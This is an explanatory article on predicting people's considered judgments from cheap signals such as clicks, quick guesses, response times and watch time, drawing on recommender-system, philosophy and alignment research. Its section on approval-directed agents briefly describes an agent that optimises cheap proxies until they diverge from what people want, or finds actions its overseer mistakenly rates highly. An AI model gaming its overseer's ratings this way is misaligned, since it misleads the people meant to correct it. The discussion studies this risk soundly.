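# Predicting considered human judgments from cheap signals

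## Costly judgments and cheap signals

Predicting considered human judgments from cheap signals is a way of estimating what people would conclude after long thought, without paying them to think that long every time. A researcher collects a small number of careful verdicts, pairs them with reactions that cost almost nothing to record, such as clicks or first guesses, and fits a statistical model that predicts the verdicts from the reactions. The method can be used on video platforms and news feeds, in assessing research papers, and in training language models. In each case, it is easier to skip the verdicts and use only the reactions.

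In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) imagine a student who gets recommendations from a site that ranks video lectures by clicks, likes and shares. A click takes a second. Sometimes a quick reaction is enough, because anyone can tell at once that a lecture is inaudible or off-topic. But a lecture may look useful and still contain many mistakes that someone can find only by tracking down the sources. Evans and colleagues suppose that this takes five hours per lecture. A million lectures would then take five million hours, or about 2,500 people checking full-time for a year. A slide deck on the same work, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), assumes two hours of expert work per lecture, at a guessed price of $100, or $100 million for a million lectures.

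The verdict the student would reach after all that checking is a *considered judgment*, meaning what a person would conclude or endorse after enough time, information and reflection. Datasets contain *slow labels* rather than considered judgments themselves. A slow label is a recorded answer from some costly procedure, and it serves as the best available measurement of a considered judgment. The two can differ, because an expert may check carefully and still get it wrong. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides from 2017, Evans acknowledges this about the political fact-checks he used as labels.

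A *fast judgment* is an explicit answer that a person gives in roughly 30 seconds or less. Evans and colleagues classify judgments by time and use of outside information rather than by type of thinking, so quick arithmetic counts as fast even though it is analytical. Fast judgments are one kind of *cheap signal*, or proxy, which is an easily observed reaction that carries some information about the considered judgment. Other examples are clicks and videos abandoned halfway. Evans also includes advertising revenue and stock prices.

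*Engagement* is the part of this that platforms log: clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. According to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, recommender systems usually weight each type of interaction by how strong a sign of value it seems to be, add up the results, and use a machine-learning model to predict which items will score highest. A *preference model* outputs a score for how much a person would prefer or approve of an item. The term applies regardless of how much thought went into the preferences, so it covers both a model trained on snap choices between two lectures and one trained on the verdicts of historians who checked both.

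### How the arrangement works

The builder of such a system first decides whose judgment it should predict and how the slow labels will be produced. For example, a historian might spend an afternoon on each lecture. The builder then gathers cheap signals on as many lectures as she can and slow labels on a small sample of them. She needs both for the same lectures to learn how one relates to the other. Next she fits a model that estimates a lecture's slow label from what she knows about the lecture, and she tests the estimates on slow labels that she kept out of the fitting. The estimates can then be used to rank search results, pick recommendations or serve as the score on which another model trains.

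Evans writes h\*(x) for the judgment that a person, Alice, would make about an item x after long deliberation and research (his example is five days), and h(x; t) for her guess after t seconds. The prediction problem is to get from the guesses to h\*. His illustration has Alice state the probability that each of four political claims is true:

| Claim | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | After long deliberation |
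|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut the Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Sharia law, Alice's guess after twenty seconds was as good as her answer after five days, so the extra time would have been wasted. On Keynesian economics, nine minutes did not help her. In the other two rows, her guesses move towards her final answer, apart from one small move away from it. A model trained on many rows like these can learn when an early guess is reliable. An early guess of 50% is also useful, because it marks an item on which the model's prediction should stay uncertain.

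This depends on deliberation being gradual. Evans and colleagues compare it to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is stopped and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. They grant that some tasks don't work this way, since a person halfway through a long calculation may have no idea of the result. When early answers are informative and people also report their confidence, a fixed budget spent on a mixture of fast and slow judgments may predict considered judgments better than the same budget spent on slow ones alone. The same group built a dataset to test this conjecture.

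### Input, noisy label, objective

A team that uses clicks to find good lectures may be doing any of three things, and people often confuse them.

Suppose that the click is an input. The model f then takes the lecture x together with its cheap signal s, and the builder chooses f so as to make the average of

(h\*(x) − f(x, s))²

as small as possible over the lectures that have slow labels. The historians' verdicts determine what a click is worth. If lurid titles attract clicks and the lectures behind them fail the fact-check, the fitted weight on clicks will fall, and it may well go below zero. Evans gives a particular reason for supplying cheap signals at the moment of prediction. Judging a political claim or a history lecture is probably "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it reliably only if it could do more or less anything that people can do. A person's twenty-second guess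 brings some human understanding into the calculation that the model lacks. The drawback is that somebody has to react to every new item first, and a lecture that went online a minute ago has no viewers.

A click can also fill in for a missing verdict during training, as a noisy label. Here f sees only the lecture itself, and the builder minimises

Σ (h\*(x) − f(x))² + λ Σ (s(x) − f(x))²,

with the first sum running over the few lectures that have slow labels and the second over the many that have only a cheap signal, put on the same scale. The number λ sets how far to trust the cheap signal. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation that ran the work with Evans, describes quick judgments as noisy labels or alternatively as a regulariser, which is an extra term that discourages the model from fitting quirks of a small sample. In either role the aim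 remains to predict slow judgments. The finished model can score a lecture that nobody has watched. But the arrangement is delicate. With a million clicks against five hundred verdicts, a careless choice of λ yields a model that has in effect learned to predict clicks, and only a comparison with held-out verdicts will reveal it. Nor do more clicks help if most viewers fall for the same thing.

When the click becomes the objective, the system learns to predict s and shows whatever has the highest predicted s, and h\* plays no part. This is the only one of the three uses in which the cheap signal replaces the considered judgment. The replacement is easy to miss because the engineers may have chosen their signals believing that they reflect value. The weighted formulas that the Partnership on AI describes also make this replacement, unless someone sets the weights by checking them against slow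 labels. Without that check, a lecture full of errors counts as a success if everybody clicks on it, and nothing the system measures would show otherwise.

Platforms use engagement as a means to retention, according to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), and feeds ranked by it retain users far better over the long run than chronological feeds do. Teams receive short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. One objection to collecting slow labels is that a site meant to entertain has little need of them, since people know quickly whether something entertains them. Evans and colleagues reply that users sometimes want more than entertainment, such as to learn something or make a business decision. The reply seems right, but it also narrows the problem, because the gap between a click and a considered judgment matters most when the user would have wanted the five hours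 of checking but could not do it.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers in the field became interested in slow judgments through alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed agents". Most discussion of advanced AI had assumed a system that pursues a goal. In Christiano's proposal, an agent called Arthur instead estimates, before each action, how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available option *if Hugh considered it at length*. Arthur then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

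Christiano expected this design to fail more gently than a goal-directed one. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions lazily, Arthur behaves lazily, and Hugh can notice. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions can be no better than the weaker of their two judgments.

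The ratings also need to be designed carefully. In an example of Christiano's, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. His prediction is sound, but the ratings are badly designed because they record only which action is best, not how much worse a collapse is than a detour. Christiano also conceded a deeper worry that an agent searching for high ratings may find actions that Hugh mistakenly rates highly because he does not understand them.

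Hugh cannot deliberate over every action, or there would be no point in having Arthur, so approval direction needs a predictor of slow judgments. In his slides, Evans contrasts two objectives for an agent, the approval an action would receive after slow judgment and a reward built from cheap signals. The cheap reward needs no expensive data and suits standard methods. Because it correlates with slow judgment, optimising it may go well at first, but it "will ultimately diverge". Evans asserts this without deriving it, so the divergence still needs a mathematical argument, but the lecture site example makes it plausible. Early on, a recommender can raise its clicks by dropping inaudible and irrelevant lectures, which the student would also want. Once those are gone, it has to get more clicks in other ways, and improving a lecture's title is easier than improving its footnotes.

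Evans asks that optimising for slow judgments be *competitive*, meaning that it should work about as well as optimising for cheap signals on practical tasks, such as running a voice assistant like Siri. It should be similarly fast in use, need a training set of similar size, and not take, for instance, twenty times longer to train. Presumably this is because companies would otherwise not use it. A company that could train on a slightly worse objective in a twentieth of the time would probably do so, whatever the long-run consequences. These conditions also explain why Evans still uses cheap signals after rejecting them as the objective. Five-day deliberations are too slow to fill a large training set, but quick judgments can fill most of it if they serve as inputs or noisy labels.

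Evans and colleagues suggest that a system that made thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could surpass human abilities, and that people could still follow what it was doing. Ought connects the problem with *distillation*, which means training a fast model to imitate the output of a slow and careful process. The fast model would then take part in a still more careful process, and so on. Ought also wants the predictor to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, because a system that people are to trust will meet unfamiliar situations. A predictor that recognises such a situation can ask a human or fall back on an action known to be safe.

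Recommender systems offered a way to try the idea on real people. Christiano (2016) proposed in *Optimizing the news feed* that social media rank posts by what users would endorse on reflection. In the discussion that followed, he gave better than even odds that within five years Google or Facebook would run a service that surveyed users in detail about what they wanted to see and explicitly optimised for the answers. A sceptical reader replied that Facebook already had a panel of users judging the quality of its feed, but weighed their answers against engagement and revenue and was unlikely to stop doing so. Academic researchers later tried something closer to Christiano's idea on a small scale. In an account published by the Social Science Research Council, they describe working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on an experimental ranking that responds to direct feedback from users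 who volunteer for the study.

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders should serve what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. They expected this work to carry over to more advanced AI, because recommenders have vast numbers of users and give quick evidence of whether a method works. They also raised the objections that companies might solve the problem unaided once a solution became profitable, and that success with feeds might create false confidence in methods that fail on more capable systems. They later added a note that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak and speculative, so their case depends mostly on the work carrying over to more advanced AI. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, in *What are you optimizing for?*, also looked to alignment research for ways to learn what users value,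 and named informed deliberative judgments as one of four directions to pursue.

All of these proposals depend on the phrase "if he considered it at length", which Christiano's procedure leaves undefined. One critic of approval direction observed that the agent must learn what this phrase means and must also start from an accurate picture of the person doing the considering. This may be manageable for a history lecture, since most people have a fair idea of what checking one involves, but it is harder for a news feed. A user might endorse one feed after thinking alone for an hour and another after arguing with friends for a month, and more data on her clicks would not show which of these judgments the model should predict.

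## What counts as a considered judgment

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls listed seven conditions that a moral judgment must meet to count as considered. The judge must not face punishment for deciding one way rather than the other, and must not stand to gain from the decision. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, let everyone concerned state their side, and feel certain of the verdict. Competent judges must also reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. Rawls wanted to use these verdicts to test principles, and a verdict derived from a principle would agree with that principle even if the principle were bad.

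None of the conditions sets a minimum number of hours. A historian could spend a week assessing a lecture and still not meet them if the lecturer is her friend. Most of the conditions for moral disputes also apply to lectures, but the last doesn't, because applying a written rule about sources is part of a fact-checker's job.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls later shortened the requirements in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He also thought that we could discard judgments made with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a judgment held with low confidence is likely to be abandoned during reflection, but that this is no reason to discard it beforehand. Anyone who collects slow labels should side with Raz, because a team that drops every lecture on which the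 historian hesitated keeps only the easy ones, and its training data then has no cases where the right answer is "unclear".

For Rawls, reflection starts from considered judgments. A person looks for general principles that would account for her judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes whichever she is less willing to keep. When her principles and judgments agree, she is in *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose a user believes that a feed should show people whatever they click on, but also that it should not show betting adverts to a man who is trying to stop gambling, even though he clicks on them every time. She will probably restrict the principle to choices that people would stand by. In a *narrow* equilibrium she stops there, having made her original opinions consistent. In a *wide* one she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them,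 and any relevant psychology or economics, and any of her opinions may have changed as a result.

Christiano asks how Hugh would rate an action if Hugh considered it at length. That is close to asking how Hugh would rate it in wide reflective equilibrium. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever reach that state, so we may be trying to predict judgments from a state that nobody has ever been in.

Rawls accepted that a person might have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection could affect where she ended up. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this concern. It found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Similarly, a historian would probably judge a mediocre lecture differently just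 after watching a terrible one. Showing each rater the lectures in a different order averages the effect out over the dataset but leaves it in each individual verdict.

### What a better-informed self would want

A student choosing a lecture wants to know what would be good for her, and moral principles may not come into it. According to Norlin's (1995) review, *full-information accounts* equate a person's good, roughly, with what she would choose for her own sake if she completely grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, her circumstances and the lives open to her. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains that these accounts are attractive because the motivations that count are the person's own, however unlikely the hypothetical circumstances, so her good cannot turn out to be something she has no reason to care about.

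For a lecture this works well enough. The better-informed student is the same student, except that she knows which claims are false and how the other lectures compare. It works less well for choices that change the person who makes them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the examples of a secular or a religious life, and a life in the arts or in business. She asks how anyone could compare the loves and hates, pleasures and pains, that she would have as the different people she would become. An adviser who understood each of these lives from the inside would be a strange person, and might not care about much of what the chooser cares about. Yet a person's good must connect with what she cares about, which is the premise of one of Rosati's two objections.

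Idealisation also removes limits that shape what people value. A student's ideal self, with unlimited patience, might recommend a forty-hour lecture series even though the actual student has an exam on Friday. The usual fix is to ask what the ideal self would want the actual self to do, given the actual self's limits. That rules out the lecture series, but it doesn't help if the ideal self has come to want different things altogether.

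Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if and because a suitably idealised version of her would value it. Different ways of idealising her produce different selves, and she must decide how much authority to give each. Carlsmith compares a world of happy puppies with the world that an enormously enhanced version of himself would like best. He thinks the puppies are a pretty safe bet because he can see their appeal now. He concludes that hypothetical selves have no authority over what a person values unless she chooses to give it to them.

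A builder who picks a procedure for producing slow labels makes that choice for her users. She can reduce the risk by idealising in small steps, each of which the user approves beforehand. The student reads the fact-check and says whether she still wants the lecture. If she then asks to hear from someone who disputes the fact-check, she hears from him too. An early step may still favour one of her conflicting desires over another, but her approval at least remains recognisably her own.

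### Practical stand-ins

Nobody can record an ideal adviser's verdict, so every slow label comes from a more modest procedure. The easiest is to give people more time, which lets them notice mistakes but gives them no new facts.

The gain from reflection can be small. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave 1,706 people twelve problems with tempting wrong answers. One describes Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned about social justice. Most people rank her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Participants who had to give the first answer that came to mind got 52.2% right, those told to reflect deeply got 61.6%, and those given no instruction about speed got 58.9%. Rushing people clearly lowered their scores, but telling them to reflect raised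 scores by only 2.7 points compared with no instruction, and that difference was statistically doubtful. Another group answered each problem twice and improved from 50.6% to 59.0%, about the same as the group given no instruction about speed.

Knowing the relevant rule of probability mattered far more. Among people given no instruction about speed, those who failed both simple questions about a rule solved 26.5% of the matching problems, while those who passed both solved 68.5%. Extra time is of little use to people who don't know the rule. But the reflective group typically spent only about 41 seconds on a question, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of five hours of checking, and Lawson and colleagues warn against extending the results to choices based on subjective preferences.

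In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose between pairs of stocks, using predictions from four experts whose track records were on the screen. People told to reflect took 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for people told to be quick, and matched the statistically best answer 91% of the time, compared with 87%. The same model of choice fitted most people in both groups, and the researchers found no sign that reflection changed people's strategy. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 249 people who differed in how reflective they were, although it compares different people rather than the same people thinking for longer.

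This is encouraging because quick choices should be quite useful for predicting slow ones if both come from much the same process. However, both groups of stock-pickers had everything they needed in front of them, and even the "deliberate" choices took only nine seconds, which makes them fast judgments in the sense used by Evans and colleagues.

Reflection can also make answers worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. The average correlation with the tasters' rankings was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams, but only 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to take the ones that former students had rated highly. Wilson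 and Schooler suggest that people write down whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. A student who dislikes the tasters' favourite jam may not be mistaken, but this objection is weaker for the course study, because its standard came from students who had taken the courses.

Access to sources gives people information they could not get by thinking alone. In Evans's example, Alice's view of Keynesian economics did not change in nine minutes, but it did after long deliberation and research. However, the person decides what to look up and when to stop, and many people stop at the first source that agrees with them.

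Discussion helps with that, since other people raise objections she wouldn't have looked for. The political scientist James Fishkin devised *deliberative polling* to measure the effects of discussion. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and then repeat the survey. Eight Texas electricity companies ran such polls with their customers between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, so an ordinary poll would have underestimated their informed support by 32 points. The rise doesn't establish that the later answers were better, because the weekend combined reading, argument, expert advice and the company of people who were also changing their minds, and the figures can't separate these influences.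 The polls also recorded only what customers said they would pay, which may differ from what they would actually pay.

With hindsight, a person judges after the consequences are known. The student who has sat her exam knows something about the lecture that no fact-checker could have told her. Luck gets into the verdict, though, since the one topic that the lecture covered well may have happened to come up. Hindsight has a further difficulty that follows from Rosati's examples, because people come to value some of what they have chosen. A feed that gradually taught its users to enjoy outrage might earn excellent reviews from them a year later. (Developers of language models have also tried to train on hindsight.)

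Expert assessment replaces the user's judgment with that of someone who already knows the subject. It is often the only practical way to find errors in a specialised lecture, but an expert can establish that a lecture is accurate without knowing whether it would bore a particular student. A student answering a satisfaction survey knows whether she was bored, but she usually doesn't know whether the lecturer got the dates right.

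### The second gap

A platform can interrupt a video to ask the viewer how she likes it, and take a single tap as the answer. The tap adds information to watch time, because she may be watching a video she dislikes. But it is still a cheap signal, because it records a fast judgment, made in a second or two, halfway through a video, when she wants to dismiss the question. The platform therefore shouldn't treat taps as the truth and judge every other signal by how well it predicts them.

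There are two gaps, one between the logged behaviour and the rating a viewer taps, and one between that rating and what the viewer would conclude after checking. Testing a model against held-out ratings measures only the first. Nearly everyone may give five stars to a fluent lecture full of invented quotations, and a model that predicts five stars will then score almost perfectly, even if viewers would rate the lecture lower after checking the quotations.

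High correlations on both sides of the tap don't close the gap. Suppose that a model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with taps, and that taps have a correlation of 0.7 with considered judgments. One might expect the model to do reasonably well on considered judgments too. In general, if the two known correlations are a and b, the third can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

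The correlation between the model's predictions and considered judgments could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It is 0.49 if the model's errors in predicting taps are unrelated to the taps' errors as a guide to considered judgments. But it could be about zero if the model has learned exactly the part of people's tapping that reflection would undo, such as a liking for confident voices. The only way to find out is to collect some considered judgments on the same videos. Platforms also have to correct for the many viewers who ignore the question, but even a perfect correction would only yield the taps that everybody would have given, not their considered judgments.

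### How far a person agrees with herself

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls required a considered judgment to be stable. If competent judges decide a type of case one way one day and another way the next, none of those verdicts is a considered judgment. Researchers who collect labels treat stability as a matter of degree and measure it by *test-retest reliability*, the agreement between a person's answers to the same questions on two occasions.

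It limits how accurate any predictor can appear. Suppose that a historian marks 100 lectures as reliable or unreliable, and marks them again a month later without seeing her earlier answers. She gives the same verdict on 82. Assume that she has a settled view of each lecture and that each recorded answer departs from it with the same probability e, independently of the other. Her two answers match when both express the settled view or both depart from it, so

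(1 − e)² + e² = 0.82,

which gives e = 0.1. Now imagine a model that knows her settled view of every lecture. Tested against one set of her answers, it would score about 90%, because about ten of those answers are slips of hers. A real model that scores 88% may look mediocre next to a perfect 100, but it has almost nothing left to gain on this test.

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure is the correlation r between the two sets of answers. Under similar assumptions, a predictor's expected correlation with one set is at most √r, which is 0.8 when r is 0.64. A good model's predictions can therefore match a person's recorded answers somewhat better than her own repeated answers do, because the predictions don't contain her slips.

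Collecting more answers for each lecture raises the maximum accuracy a predictor can reach. If the historian judges each lecture three times and the majority verdict becomes the label, the chance of a wrong label falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the judging takes three times as much work. Repeating the questions too soon gives a misleading estimate of her error rate, because she remembers her earlier answers. If she waits a year, some of the differences between her answers will be real changes of mind.

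The ceiling also holds only if the person's errors are unpredictable. A click recorded in the same sitting as the rating may reflect the same bad mood, and a model that uses the click can then beat the ceiling by predicting her mood. Answers from another day would reveal this. A retest would not reveal a mistake she makes every time, so a historian who always trusts the same unreliable archive will look consistent.

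### When experts and users differ

Suppose the historian reports errors in a lecture and gives it two stars because of them, while the student gives it five. If the student hasn't read the report, there is little to argue about. On a full-information account, the report is good evidence of what she would think if she knew more, and better evidence than her own rating. The dispute begins if she has read the report, accepts it, and still gives five stars because the lecture made her want to study history.

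Those who would side with the historian can argue that the student will repeat the errors to people who never agreed to the tradeoff, and that most users will never read a report, so a site that defers to users will in practice defer to uninformed ones. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* makes a point about motivation that supports the other side. If the question is what is good for the student, a standard that ignores everything she cares about after learning the facts seems to describe someone else's good.

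Rawls's description of a competent judge does not automatically favor either the historian or the student. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, be willing to reconsider, and be able to imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. She must not take her own preferences as the measure of other people's. The historian may fail this last requirement, and the student may not know the facts. Rawls also refuses to define competence by the verdicts a judge gives, since the argument would then be circular. A team makes this mistake when it removes raters for disagreeing with its experts.

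There is some reason to check an expert panel's record before deferring to it, because people may respect a five-hour verdict partly for the time it took. In research that PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* describes, people strongly preferred the slow, careful reasoner on objective problems even when both reasoners were described as equally accurate. However, Oktar and Lombrozo found in five preregistered experiments that people recommend intuition for some decisions, and they link this to a belief that intuitive choices are more authentic. For example, a listener could reasonably deny that an afternoon of analysis has any authority over which song she loves.

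The philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises two people who have reached different equilibria to find the step where they diverged and ask whether either would now revise it. The historian and the student agree about the errors but diverged over what a lecture is for. A team can record both answers by having historians judge accuracy and having students who have seen the historians' report judge the lecture's worth to them. A model could learn to predict the average of the two stars and the five very well, but that 3.5 would be a label that neither the historian nor the student holds.

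## What quick reactions and viewing behaviour reveal

Once a team has decided whose judgment to predict, it has to choose which signals to use. The same reaction can have very different causes. A student who closes a lecture after forty seconds may have disliked it, or she may have found the one formula she needed. The team therefore needs some idea of what produces each signal, because that determines which considered judgments the signal can help predict and when it will mislead.

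### First impressions

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 38 results in which judges rated a person after seeing or hearing a "thin slice" of that person's behaviour, lasting at most five minutes. The studies compared the ratings with an outcome, such as a supervisor's opinion of a therapist or whether a speaker was lying. All 38 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.39 and a median of 0.30. For detecting lies, the average was 0.31.

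Predictions didn't improve significantly with longer slices. The average correlation was 0.33 for slices under thirty seconds and 0.45 for slices of four to five minutes, but only four results used the longest slices, and the comparison is between different studies with different tasks. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* makes a fairer comparison by using slices cut from the same five-minute videos. One-minute slices lost some predictive power, but two of them together lost little for five of the six behaviours the researchers coded.

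With two equally common outcomes, a correlation of 0.39 improves accuracy by about 20 percentage points over guessing, from 50% to nearly 70%. Ambady and Rosenthal instead compare nearly 70% correct classification with a thin slice to about 30% without one, which can make the improvement sound twice as large. They also mention Kraut's earlier criticism that people detecting lies rarely get more than 65% right when guessing would give 50%.

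The same researchers got much higher correlations in studies of teachers. In *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal showed nine students three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers. The students rated the teachers on 15 qualities, such as warmth and confidence. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.76 with the end-of-semester evaluations from the teachers' own classes. For 13 high-school teachers, the correlation with the principal's ratings was 0.68. Other judges saw clips of only five or two seconds, and their correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.71. The teachers' physical attractiveness explains little of this, because adjusting for it lowered the university correlation only from 0.76 to 0.74.

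The sample was only thirteen teachers, though, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. The high-school principal also gave every teacher either 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation to predict.

These correlations describe panels of judges, and an individual does worse. The average of the nine students' ratings had a reliability of 0.85, but a single student's ratings had a reliability of only 0.36. If the students' errors were independent, one student's ratings would have a correlation of roughly

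0.76 × √(0.36 / 0.85) ≈ 0.49

with the evaluations. A lecture site with thousands of viewers can average many first impressions, so this needn't be a serious obstacle. It does mean that one viewer's first impression is weak evidence.

Averaging removes only the errors on which judges differ. If a confident manner impresses everybody, it will impress both the strangers watching the clip and the students evaluating the teacher, and their ratings will correlate highly whether or not anyone learned much. Ambady and Rosenthal accept that student achievement might be the best measure of teaching, but say that such data are very hard to get. They cite research in which student evaluations correlate with learning. Even so, a silent clip doesn't show whether the lecturer has the dates right, so it could help predict the historian's verdict only if lecturers with a good manner also tend to be accurate.

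### Response time

When a student picks one of two lectures, the site can record both her choice and how long she took. Psychologists often explain the connection between choice and time with the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a person accumulates evidence as she compares options A and B. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the option she likes better, with some random movement. She picks A if the total reaches a, and B if it reaches −a.

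Let u be how much more she values A than B. When u is large, the total drifts quickly to the boundary, so she answers fast and nearly always the same way. When u is close to zero, the total wanders, and she answers slowly and less consistently. The boundary a represents her caution: a cautious person needs more evidence before she commits herself. The probability that she picks A, and her average decision time, are

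P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au)) and E[t] = (a/u) × tanh(au).

The formula for P(A) on its own is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores.

Suppose a is 1. A student with u = 2 picks A 98.2% of the time, and one with u = 4 picks it 99.97% of the time. After twenty choices each, both will probably have picked A every time, and a team that looks only at their choices can't tell them apart. But their average decision times are 0.48 and 0.25, so the second student takes about half as long.

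Li and colleagues (2024) built an estimator on this difference in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals u/a. They assume that a person's liking for an option is a weighted sum of its features, which lets them combine the ratios from many pairs in one linear regression. One of their examples is an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. A customer who skips at once probably dislikes the product more than one who pauses first.

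To test the estimator, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the participants in three existing datasets. They then simulated a system that had limited time with each person to find their favourite option. Adding decision times reduced the system's errors in all three datasets. Most of the benefit comes from choices where the person has a strong preference. When a person likes the options almost equally, decision times help little, but they don't make the results worse.

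The simulated answers came from the drift-diffusion model, which the estimator also assumes, so the results show how useful response times are if the theory is right. Real people introduce further problems. A paid rater who clicks quickly may not be paying attention, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. People also differ in how cautious they are. Because the estimator recovers u/a rather than u, it ranks one person's options correctly, but a careful person will appear to have weaker preferences than a hasty person with equally strong preferences. The estimator also assumes that a given person takes the same time to read the options on every question, which is doubtful when one pair of answers is two lines long and the next fills a page.

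Economists also use response times to infer which option someone prefers. A student who picks lecture A over lecture B 60% of the time might slightly prefer A on most days and strongly prefer B on the rest, in which case B could be better for her on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that noisy choices alone can't rule this out without an assumption about the noise. They prove that response times can. If she picks A more often, and is generally at least as quick when she picks A as when she picks B, then she likes A more.

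The same problem arises across people. Suppose six raters slightly prefer one answer and four strongly prefer another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that a model trained on such choices may not rank the answers by their average value to the raters. Response times could show that the four raters care more. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a new person's choices cannot always adapt to her preferences, but a model also given her response times can. Both results rely on the drift-diffusion model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, with a training objective designed so that small errors in estimating response times don't bias the learned preferences.

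Quick reactions and viewing behaviour indicate how strongly a person prefers something now. A student who instantly picks the lecture with the more famous speaker may change her mind after a fact-check, so fast choices should get extra weight only where the judgments people make after careful thought support doing so.

### Watching part of a video

Watch time is a flawed signal because a video's length limits how long anyone can watch it. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) introduces a useful concept for this problem. A viewer's *counterfactual watch time* is how long she would have watched if the video had been long enough. The recorded watch time is either this or the video's length, whichever is shorter.

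For example, suppose that one viewer is bored and would leave after 15 seconds, while another is interested and would stay for ten minutes:

| Length of video | Bored viewer | Interested viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 15 s (100%) | 15 s (100%) |
| 5 minutes | 15 s (5%) | 5 min (100%) |
| 40 minutes | 15 s (0.6%) | 10 min (25%) |

The interested viewer is equally interested in the video in every row, but her watch time is forty times higher for the longest video than for the shortest. A system that maximises watch time will therefore favour long videos. *DVR* (2022) reports that recommendation models amplify this bias, recommending more long videos than the viewing data would justify.

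Dividing watch time by the video's length gives the *completion ratio*, the share of the video that someone watched, but this favours short videos instead of long ones. The bored viewer scores 100% on the 15-second clip because it ended before she could leave, while the interested viewer scores only 25% on the 40-minute lecture after watching for ten minutes. A system that maximises completion would therefore fill the feed with very short clips.

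A better method is to compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. Zhan (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, explains what such a correction should remove. Length affects which videos a platform shows, and this causes the bias. Length also affects how long people watch for reasons that belong to the video itself, and the correction should preserve that effect. Zhan's method predicts where a view falls among comparable views, and it improved watch-time predictions on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. (YouTube also corrects for duration.)

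Comparing by length still cannot separate the two viewers in the top row of the table, because both finished the clip. *Counteracting Duration Bias* criticises earlier corrections for treating all completed views as equally strong signs of interest. In real data, viewers who finish some videos give explicit feedback more often than viewers who finish others. Its proposed method estimates the counterfactual watch time instead, and it did better on three datasets and in a live test. But that estimate covers minutes nobody watched, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

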